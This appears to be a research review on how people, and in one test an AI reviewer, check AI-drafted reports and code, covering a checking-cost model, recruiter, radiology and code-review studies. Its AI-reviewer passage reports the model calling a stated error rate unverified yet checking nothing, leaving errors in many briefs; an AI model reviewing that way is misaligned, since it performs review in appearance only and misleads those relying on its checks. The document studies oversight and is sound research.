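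$$V + q\,[\,s(V)\,R + (1 - s(V))\,c\,]$$

Checking for one more minute adds one minute to this total. It also brings a chance of finding an error that would otherwise slip through, which saves $c - R$ minutes. The expected saving from that extra minute is approximately:

$$\underbrace{q\,e^{-V/\kappa}}_{\text{chance of a hidden error}} \times \frac{1}{\kappa} \times (c - R)$$

The reviewer should stop when this saving has fallen to one minute. At that point, the chance that the draft still has a hidden error is:

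$$q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

If a draft's risk of error is already below $q^\dagger$ at the start, checking it isn't worth the time. Otherwise, solving for $V$ gives the best checking time:

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}$$

Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with later. The threshold $q^\dagger$ is then 5/590, or 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors found | Drafts with an error after review |
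|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column stays level because the reviewer always stops at the same remaining risk, though a worse draft takes longer to reach it. Until the AI is good enough that nobody needs to check its drafts, improving it makes the work faster but leaves the same number of errors. Making errors easier to find does reduce the number left. If links from each figure to its source halved $\kappa$ to 2.5 minutes, the remaining risk would fall to 0.42%.

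The third column matters more for measuring reliance. As drafts improve from a 10% error rate to 1%, this ideal reviewer's hit rate falls from 92% to 15%. Researchers who planted errors and looked only at the hit rate would conclude that the reviewer had become complacent, even though the reviewer is doing exactly what the costs justify.

### What the result depends on

The result that the residual rate stays level depends on several assumptions. The reviewer knows the error rate and the costs, never damages a sound unit and always repairs an error correctly. The reviewer also sets the checking time in advance and uses all of it, even after finding an error. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error, better drafts lead to slightly worse final work. Lijo calculates that errors then remain in 0.60% of drafts when 30% start with one, and in 0.84% when only 2% do.

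The results also depend on the shape of the detection curve. When Lijo tried curves in which a hidden error becomes easier or harder to find as the review goes on, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of drafts with a residual error changed as the AI improved.

A less obvious assumption is that $\kappa$ stays the same as the AI improves. If the AI stops making blatant mistakes first, the remaining mistakes will take longer to find. Suppose the share of drafts with an error falls from 10% to 5%, but $\kappa$ doubles to 10 minutes. The best checking time falls only from 12.3 to 10.8 minutes, and the share of drafts with an error after review doubles to 1.7%. So a reviewer who always spends the best amount of time checking could still let more errors through with a better AI.

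Reviewers also have to know how good the AI is. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes that only 1% do. The reviewer checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and leaves errors in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. Including the time later lost to those errors, each draft takes 33.5 minutes more than it would if the reviewer knew the true error rate. Believing that the AI is ten times worse than it is adds about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but finding more errors saves some of that time later. The net loss is only 7 minutes, so a reviewer who is unsure should lean towards distrust. Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, reviewers who overestimate an AI never check more than well-informed ones and never leave fewer errors, as long as the model's other assumptions hold.

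An organisation needs a lot of evidence to justify not checking drafts at all. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, it would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. A reviewer who stops checking after twenty good drafts may be right about the AI, but twenty error-free drafts are compatible with an error rate of almost 14%.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic AI. Claude reviewed draft briefs that gave nine financial figures for three companies, and it could look up the true figures one at a time in the companies' filings. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and an error in the final brief counted as 600 minutes lost. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

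In the main comparison, 12 of 40 drafts (30%) had a planted error. When the instructions gave the true rate, the AI checked thoroughly and every final brief was correct. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the AI made no lookups for 29 of the 40 drafts, and nine of the final briefs (22.5%) contained an error. The AI corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors remained only where it hadn't looked up such a line. Lijo could establish this only because the log recorded each lookup.

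Skipping the check was a reasonable response to the instructions, given the stated error rate of 3%. The result was more worrying when Lijo repeated the test and told the AI to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Errors remained in 17.5% of the briefs.

In a separate set of 120 reviews with truthful error rates, the AI checked either all nine figures or none 96% of the time, rather than reducing its checking gradually as the model predicts. It usually checked nothing at a 2% error rate and always checked everything at 10% or more. This also contradicts the prediction that residual errors stay level, because checking all nine figures exposed every planted error. For example, a reviewer who checked everything when 5% of drafts were flawed would leave no errors, but if the drafts improved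 so that only 4% were flawed and the reviewer stopped checking, 4% of briefs would still contain errors.

None of this is evidence about people. The AI had precise costs in its instructions and acted on them, whereas people have to guess the costs and can get tired or bored.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports the best-known experiment on whether people check an AI's work less when the AI is better. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 applications for a software job that required mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew how good each one was at mathematics.

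Some recruiters worked alone, while others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was and had 12 practice applications with feedback. The table gives estimates for the next 32 applications, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Correct decisions |
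|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 | 8.1 | 72.3% |
| 75% | 30.2 | 8.7 | 75.4% |
| 85% | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 18.8 | 8.1 | 84.8% |

Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI. They clicked to open sections of the application about equally often with both. They seem to have looked at much the same information for longer with the 75% AI, perhaps because they were thinking harder about whether to accept the recommendation. A study that recorded only clicks would have found no effect on effort.

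Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can make people careless enough to do worse overall. The evidence that recruiters spent less time with a better AI is strong, but the evidence that they made worse decisions is weak. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also took recruiters' confidence into account, the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

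Collins (2024) makes a more basic objection in *Human-AI collaboration*. Recruiters with the 85% AI were right only 74% of the time, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had copied it. They lost accuracy by overriding good recommendations, not by checking too little. Collins also notes that the instructions for the two groups differed in more than the percentage. They described the better AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some", so the wording could have caused the difference in effort.

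Applications also differ from most drafts because the recruiters couldn't look up an applicant's test score. With extra time they could think more carefully, but they still couldn't confirm the score. An analyst who doubts a sales figure can check it against the accounts, so an extra minute of review may help far more.

A fall in checking time can also come from practice. With the 75% AI, the extra time recruiters spent per application fell from 12.5 seconds in the first half of the main task to 7.8 seconds in the second, while their gain in accuracy over recruiters working alone stayed about the same.

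### When errors become rare

A larger body of research concerns people who search images for something that is usually absent. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in displays somewhat like those at airport baggage checks. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found it with letters, driving hazards and medical images.

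Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists saw showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work.

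The radiologists knew that the second condition was an experiment, so the two conditions differed in more than the rate of cancer. But Evans and colleagues argue that people should, if anything, try harder when they believe the patients are real. The study is the closest parallel to reviewing good AI drafts at work, because the reviewers were experts who could take their time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the published average may be too high. The shift toward needing more evidence was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Researchers who give such feedback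 after each draft may therefore find more misses than would occur at work, where people often never hear about their mistakes.

Requiring more evidence when errors are rare is partly sensible, because the best criterion also rises. But some misses have nothing to do with weighing evidence. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the basic experiment but let half of their 20 participants correct their previous answer. Without corrections, people missed 10% of common targets and 31% of rare ones. With corrections, they missed 4% and 10%, and the difference was not significant. Many participants had seen the target but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. Dewis and colleagues identified mind wandering as another cause, and it explained most of the low-prevalence effect in most of their analyses.

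The effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. But Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, people spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The frequency of each kind of target seems to matter, as well as the frequency of targets overall. A reviewer who regularly finds wrong dates in AI drafts may still overlook a rarer error, such as an invented court case.

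Two experiments suggest that changing what people expect can reduce misses. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026), people labeled medical images, 20% of which showed abnormal blood cells. They missed fewer abnormal cells when the cases with feedback contained a more balanced mix of normal and abnormal cells, even though abnormal cells were no more common in the real work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people were given extra searches with known targets and told afterwards how they had done. This reduced misses mainly for the kinds of target used in the extra searches. If reviewing drafts works the same way, planting wrong figures would make reviewers better at finding wrong figures but might do little to help them find omissions.

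It is uncertain how well these findings apply to drafts. Most of the experiments used displays that people search in seconds, and none required them to read an argument or compare a claim with a source. Fleck and Mitroff's result suggests that the increase in misses is smaller when reviewers can go back and change their decisions, as they usually can with a draft. The research gives good reason to expect a higher miss rate as errors become rarer, but not to expect a rise from 7% to 30%.

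### Code reviewers who approve more

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs of the same decline in real work. They studied how people reviewed pull requests written by AI coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project that someone reviews before the project accepts it. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI pull requests.

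Yu and colleagues ordered each person's reviews from earliest to latest, then divided the combined data into ten groups by experience.

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Yu and colleagues compared each reviewer's earlier and later periods and found that approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% overall. Among the reviewers, 52% became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely and 20% did not change.

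The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes the time before anyone looks at it. A pull request that waits overnight and then gets a two-minute glance has a long review time. The data don't record active time, files opened or tests run, so we can't tell from them whether people checked more carefully.

Several simple explanations for the rise in approvals don't fit well. The typical AI pull request didn't get smaller. Experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. Reviewers also didn't become more lenient in general, because approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

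These checks don't address the possibility that people needed fewer rounds of review. The approval rate is a share of reviews, not of pull requests. If a reviewer comments twice on a pull request and then approves it, one review in three is an approval. If the reviewer comments only once before approving, the share rises to one in two, even though the same pull request is approved in both cases.

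### Habituation, workload or justified trust

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have become habituated, approving almost by reflex after many uneventful reviews. They may have had too much to review. Or they may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually good. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had come to trust the agents for good reason would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

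That argument is weak for two reasons. First, people who rightly trust a draft more should inspect it less, as Lijo's model shows. Second, comments mostly record problems, so the number of comments falls when reviewers find fewer problems. Suppose approvals average 0.3 comments and other reviews average 1.3. The rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% would then lower the overall average by about 0.15, two-thirds of the fall Yu and colleagues observed, even if nobody had changed how they inspect code.

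Workload would explain the longer waits. It less easily explains the falling approval rate for human code, unless busy reviewers save their attention for colleagues' code and approve the AI's code with little scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar effect, "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep approving an agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve.

The reviewers' trust may have been justified. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of the code, which may have improved as the makers updated the agents during 2025. The link with experience was stronger than the link with calendar date, which counts against this explanation, but not decisively. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, which would make their later pull requests better than their earlier ones regardless of the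 date.

Whether a drop in review effort harms the project depends on the missing measurement, the share of pull requests that are faulty before review. Suppose that 20% of the pull requests a reviewer first saw had a serious fault and that the reviewer caught 90% of those, which left faults in 2% of all pull requests. Later, the reviewer comments less and catches only 60%. If 5% of the pull requests are now faulty, faults still remain in 2% after review, so the reviewer has saved time without letting a larger share of faulty pull requests through. If 20% are still faulty, the same reviewing leaves faults in 8%.

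To find out which case applies, researchers could have independent experts grade a random sample of early and late pull requests, without knowing their dates or whether reviewers approved them. The grades would show whether the code had improved and how many faults reviewers had let through. Counting the bugs that users report later takes less work, but users have had more time to find bugs in early code, so each change needs the same follow-up period.

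The explanations also predict different patterns in a log of active time, lookups and tests.

| Explanation | When checking falls | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | As the drafts improve | Evidence that the drafts have become worse |
| Workload | When the queue is long | A shorter queue |
| Habituation | After a long run of uneventful reviews, even if the drafts are no better | A break in the routine |

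Reviewers' queues often grow as they gain experience, so observation alone may not separate the effects of workload from those of habituation. Researchers could separate them with an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers a long or short queue and drafts with a low or high error rate, and tells only some of them the rate. They would also plant a few errors of similar difficulty at random points in every reviewer's drafts. If long queues reduce checking from the first day, workload is the likely cause. If checking declines over weeks even with a short queue and a constant error rate that reviewers know, habituation is more likely.

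The researchers would learn the most by raising the error rate halfway through and telling reviewers about the change. Reviewers who had cut back on checking for good reason should resume within a draft or two, while those approving out of habit would continue to approve. Without the announcement, even a sensible reviewer would need time to notice the change, and one who had rightly stopped checking might never notice it.

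## What studies of AI-generated code show

A programmer can run code to see whether it works, which nobody can do with a sales report, but running it doesn't always reveal mistakes. Suppose an AI writes a 30-line function for an online shop that offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but one line checks for orders *over* $50. The programmer would have noticed a missing bracket immediately, because the program wouldn't have started. With this mistake, the program runs and gives the right answer for test orders of $20 and $80. Only a test at exactly $50 would reveal the mistake. About 97% of the function's lines are correct, but every customer who spends exactly $50 is wrongly charged for delivery.

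Researchers can measure whether people accept or edit AI-generated code. Because code can be run, they can also test the finished program and count the faults that remain.

### What a passed test proves

If sound code always passes its tests, the chance that a change is flawed even though it passed is:

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

Here $p$ is the share of changes that are flawed and $t$ is the share of flawed changes that the tests catch. Suppose 20% of an AI's changes are flawed. If the tests catch three-quarters of those, 5.9% of the changes that pass are flawed. If the tests catch only a quarter, 15.8% are flawed, and a reviewer who approves everything that passes lets through three times as many flawed changes as in the first case.

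Tests are weakest when the same AI wrote both the code and the tests. If it misread "free delivery on orders of $50 or more" as "more than $50", its test will check that a $50 order includes a delivery charge, and the faulty code will pass.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which one task asked 30 programmers to fix an AI's code for writing numbers in base 7. The code added an extra zero to every answer. Eight of the programmers only deleted the zero, so their code passed all the tests they could run but still failed in one unusual case. Scoring their work with the same tests would have missed this mistake, so researchers should hold back some tests for scoring. Even hidden tests don't cover everything a project needs. METR found that maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written patches that had passed.

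### Whether faulty code is worth starting from

In *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), software engineers thought that imperfect AI translations of code would be useful if they went through the same review and testing as a colleague's work. In *Better Together?* (2022), Weisz, Muller and colleagues tested this with 32 engineers at IBM. Each engineer translated one data structure from Java to Python alone and a different one with help from TransCoder, a translation model older than ChatGPT, with 30 minutes for each. Half received one AI translation and half received five.

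The researchers corrected every finished program until it worked and counted the errors they had to fix. They also counted how many methods (the separate operations in a program) worked without correction.

| | People alone | AI translations before editing | People with AI translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per line of code | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Methods that worked | 31.4% | 47.1% | 50.9% |

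The faulty translations helped. An engineer who ignored them and started from scratch would have relied on them too little, at least with only half an hour to work. But most of the advantage was already in the translations before anyone edited them. When Weisz and colleagues compared each person's program with the translations they had received, 17 of the 32 programs had fewer errors per line than the best translation, six fell within the range of the translations, and nine had more errors than the worst. The net improvement was about five errors per 100 lines, with no net gain in the share of methods that worked.

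People with AI help also left more mistranslated statements, such as wrong conditions, in their programs. The published percentages imply about 280 of these errors, compared with about 110 in the programs people wrote alone. People working alone left out more of the program, so they had fewer statements to get wrong, but many of the extra errors probably came from the AI. The overall error rate doesn't show this difference because it counts a missing comment the same as a wrong condition.

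Many participants could have found these errors by running their code but didn't. The odds of improving on the AI's work were about 15 times as high for people who had used Python in the past month as for those who had only used it in the past year. Getting five translations instead of one didn't change the error rate, but participants found the work more frustrating and mentally demanding with five.

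The researchers scored the errors that remained, so this study supports conclusions about both whether people chose to use a draft and how well they repaired it. It provides less evidence about unnecessary changes because the researchers did not count how often people altered correct code.

### Time spent checking and editing

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, offers suggestions while a programmer types, and the programmer can accept one by pressing a key. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied what programmers do before and after that keypress. They had 21 programmers do a short task with the August 2022 version of Copilot, then watch a recording of their session and label what they had been doing at each point. Unlike the keypresses, which were observed directly, the labels are self-reports, though the programmers gave them within minutes of finishing.

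Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%, and everything related to Copilot, including writing prompts and waiting, took about half.

Programmers accepted 34% of the suggestions, but often hadn't approved the code when they accepted it. Sometimes they planned to check it later, because they wanted to read it with colour highlighting or see what Copilot would suggest next. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked beforehand. The average checking time for the postponed checks was 3.3 seconds if researchers counted only the time before acceptance, and 15.2 seconds if they included the checking afterwards. These programmers would look careless in a log of acceptances, although many of them were practising accept-and-repair reliance.

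Mozannar and colleagues suggest measuring how much accepted code remains after some time, such as ten minutes. This would exclude suggestions that people accepted only to look at, but it would still count an unnoticed wrong condition as a success. The researchers did not score correctness, so the study can't show whether 22.4% was too much checking or too little. No one did the tasks without Copilot, so trials that time developers with and without AI, such as METR's, are better suited to testing whether the checking is worth it.

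A more recent study, *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), used a similar method, with 76 developers labeling recordings of their work. Developers in the AI group could use any assistant, and their labels showed more focus on evaluating and verifying results than those of the group without AI. But the researchers had put people who rarely or never used AI in the group without it, so the difference may partly reflect who was in each group.

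### Highlighting the code most likely to need changes

Showing programmers where to look for errors might reduce the time they spend checking AI-generated code. An AI model writes code one token at a time and assigns each possible token a probability, so one simple approach is to highlight the tokens to which the model gave a low probability. But a token often has a low probability only because there were several good options. For example, a new variable could have many suitable names, so each name has a low probability even though none is wrong.

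Vasconcelos and colleagues compared these highlights with ones that predicted what programmers would change. In June 2022, they used OpenAI's Codex model (code-davinci-002) to generate code for three short Python tasks and had six programmers correct each piece. They highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had edited. In the main experiment, 30 other programmers each did all three tasks, one with each kind of highlight and one with none, with up to ten minutes per task.

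| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens changed | n/a | 26% | 65% |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights marking likely edits than with highlights marking low-probability code, but their speed advantage over programming with no highlights was only borderline significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit makes both results harder to interpret, because 70% of participants ran out of time with no highlights or with low-probability ones, compared with 44% with likely-edit highlights.

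Highlighting the tokens that were likely to be edited changed what programmers edited. They changed 65% of these tokens when they were highlighted and 47% when they were not. Highlighting low-probability tokens made little difference (26% with highlights and 23% without).

Vasconcelos and colleagues report that 87% of tokens outside the likely-edit highlights survived, compared with 79% of tokens in code without any highlights. But the 79% includes the tokens that most needed changing. The published averages imply that, without those tokens, the survival rate in the unhighlighted code would also be about 87%. The highlights therefore seem to have increased useful edits without discouraging people from changing the rest of the code.

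The experiment was close to a best case, because the predictions came from people who had already corrected the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to code nobody had seen before. It would also never highlight a mistake that most people overlook. In the base-7 task, the only highlight was on the extra zero. Three of the nine people who saw it submitted code that failed in the unusual case, after an average of 6.8 minutes. Two of the 11 people without highlights made the same mistake after an average of 7.5 minutes, as did three of the ten with low-probability highlights after 9.1 minutes. These groups are too small to show that highlights cause overreliance. To find out, a study of highlights should include faults that aren't highlighted.

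### Telling people that an AI wrote the code

A label saying that an AI wrote the code is simpler than a highlight. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of such a label on 28 people, mostly university students. They had 20 minutes for each of three Java projects: a puzzle about finding the lowest-total path through a grid, a calculator app and a system for managing a zoo. The researchers wrote prompts that led Copilot to make typical mistakes and gave participants the resulting code, which contained 12 bugs. In the zoo project, for example, the code tried to set a lion's feather colour. Sample logs in the paper date from late 2022, so the study used an early version of Copilot.

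The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about its origin. Of the 14 people in the uninformed group, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI had written it. Everyone could use Copilot for the repairs, but not the internet. Software recorded their actions, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

| Measure | Informed | Not informed | p-value |
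|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.04 |
| Searches through the code, per task | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| Uses of Copilot, per task | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.09 |
| Seconds spent reading the instructions | 49 | 67 | 0.03 |
| Seconds of steady gaze | 254 | 207 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.04 |

Informed participants repaired about seven of the 12 bugs on average, and uninformed participants repaired about five. The informed group also searched more and found the work more demanding, although the evidence for the extra searching is weak. With so many measures and only 14 people in each group, some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

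One of Tang and colleagues' eye-tracking conclusions is doubtful. They say that informed participants paid more attention to the comments in the code, which had served as Copilot's prompts. But the ratio they report, time on code divided by time on comments, was higher in the informed group, which would mean that group paid relatively less attention to the comments.

Tang and colleagues scored successful repairs, which is a better measure than acceptance. Participants who weren't told that an AI wrote the code left 55% of the bugs in place. This is clear evidence of unit-level overreliance, though they may have noticed some of those bugs and been unable to fix them. Every section that participants had to check contained at least one bug, and Tang and colleagues don't report how often participants damaged working code. Knowing that an AI wrote the code may have helped people recognise errors,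 or it may only have made them more willing to change the code.

Some participants threw away Copilot's code and wrote their own. One of them, after spending a long time on the details of the first task, said it might be better to delete everything next time. Counting repaired bugs gives full credit to someone who starts again, but doesn't show whether that was faster than fixing Copilot's code.

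A much larger experiment casts doubt on how much labels help. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code change. Labelling the change as human or AI work had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because a label might help someone looking for bugs to fix but not someone who only has to accept or reject a change. Still, an organisation that wants to accept fewer incorrect changes has better evidence for simplifying code changes than for labelling them.

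### How people review changes from AI agents

The AI in these experiments wrote short pieces of code and sometimes got basic syntax wrong. Coding agents now write whole changes and submit them as pull requests, so the old error rates are weak evidence about current tools. Researchers can study this work on a large scale because public projects keep their review records.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other AI agents, and 16% were reviewed with visible human participation.

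Those figures depend heavily on which projects are studied, so they are weaker evidence of overreliance than they appear. Duma and colleagues also compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in projects that had both. The table gives shares of all pull requests in those projects.

| | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
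| Reviewed by people and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Reviewed only by people | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In these projects, people took part in reviewing about 30% of all pull requests, whether a person or an AI had written the code. The high overall figure comes from the remaining projects, where 74% of the AI's pull requests had no recorded review. Some of those may belong to programmers who directed an agent and read its code without commenting. The researchers counted silent approvals as no review because they couldn't tell them apart from neglect.

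The content of people's comments differed more between AI-written and human-written code than their rate of participation did. On AI-written code, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on human-written code. Such a comment may mean that the reviewer found a flaw and asked the AI to repair it, so a study that counted only the reviewer's own edits would miss the repair. Many of the other comments also give little evidence of how closely people inspected the code, because Duma and colleagues put "thanks" and "looks good to me" in the same category as detailed criticism.

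Other observational studies have mixed results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Yet reviewers also approve more AI pull requests as they gain experience with them. More rounds could mean closer scrutiny or worse code. Duma and colleagues didn't assess the code's quality, so their figures can't show whether reviewers relied on the AI too much or too little.

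### What reviewers say they need

Surveys can collect reasons that a project's records don't contain, but they rely on people's own accounts of what they do. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted AI pull requests less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them.

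| What reviewers reported | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Working through critical cases themselves is what most often convinces them | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership is a main reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were less likely to treat test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI pull requests, but they gave higher priority to inspecting the tests and running the code themselves. This makes sense if the AI wrote the tests, because a reviewer can then check whether any test covers the $50 order instead of relying on the number of passing tests.

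The many AI pull requests that no person visibly reviewed don't contradict this caution, because the survey was about what people do when they review something, while the project records include changes that nobody chose to review. The survey answers also don't show whether the extra caution is justified, since that depends on whether AI pull requests contain more faults or better-hidden ones.

Reviewers may also have good reason to reject code that works. Rahman and colleagues' *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which also draws on a survey of 239 practitioners, distinguishes whether a change is correct from whether someone can review it with reasonable effort. Respondents were more willing to review AI pull requests with a limited scope, a clear rationale, evidence beyond automated tests and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Suppose an agent submits a correct 3,000-line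 change without explanation, and checking it would take a day. If a maintainer could write a 100-line alternative in two hours, rejecting the agent's change isn't underreliance.

Scientists who write their own code often have no one to review it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed accounts collected in mid-2025 from 527 researchers, each describing a time they had used AI for programming. Just over half (52.8%) said they had run the code to check it. Only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person.

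These percentages are minimums, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only checks that people explicitly described. If someone wrote that they had looked at a graph, the researchers recorded only that inspection, although the person must have run the code to produce the graph. They also counted a vague "I tested it" as running the code, so they may have missed some automated tests.

Running code is a weaker test of whether it is correct in science than in an online shop, because researchers often don't know what the right answer looks like. An analysis that drops a tenth of the patients without warning will still produce a plausible graph. One way to catch such a mistake is to run the code on made-up data with a known answer.

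O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable relationship between researchers' confidence in their checking and the kinds of checks they described. This confidence was more closely related to the researchers' confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task. Asking people only how sure they are that they would catch an error may therefore reveal little about how they checked. O'Brien and colleagues had no access to the finished code, so they couldn't compare the researchers' confidence in their checking with the number of errors left in the code.

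## What studies of AI-drafted text show

Readers can't test a sales report by running it, as they can with code, so they usually have to check a claim against a source, or already know the answer, to tell that it is false. Some errors contradict another part of the text, such as regional sales that don't add up to the stated total, but a single wrong figure is often consistent with the rest of the report.

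Wording is also a poor guide to accuracy, because a sentence with last year's customer count reads as smoothly as one with this year's. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, the 30 clinicians interviewed gave overconfident statements without evidence as one reason they had to edit the notes. Omissions are even harder to spot. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that finding one means recognising what is absent.

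### Prompts to check an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking people a few questions about an AI's plan makes them judge its writing more carefully. They recruited 214 people online and gave each of them five writing projects. For each project, an AI had written a step-by-step plan and a draft that followed it. Two projects, a library notice and a persuasive essay, had no planted errors. The plan for analysing product reviews had a wrong step, the plan for reorganising council minutes was missing a necessary step, and the plan for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps. The drafts for these three projects carried over the errors in their plans.

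Participants first rated how ready the draft was. One group then picked a step in the plan and identified the assumption behind it. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both prompts, and the last group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone rated the draft again and wrote feedback for the AI. In this feedback, the researchers counted approval of a flawed draft as overreliance and rejection of an error-free one as underreliance. They published each group's rates as charts.

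| Prompt | People | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | Lowest | Lowest |
| What if | 50 | Highest | Second highest |
| Both | 59 | In between | Second lowest |
| None | 60 | In between | Highest |

The only significant one of these differences was that the assumptions group overrelied less than the what-if group (p = 0.008). The effect size implies a gap of no more than about 20 percentage points. No group differed significantly from the people without a prompt on either measure. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance, but these comparisons could also mean that the what-if prompt increased it.

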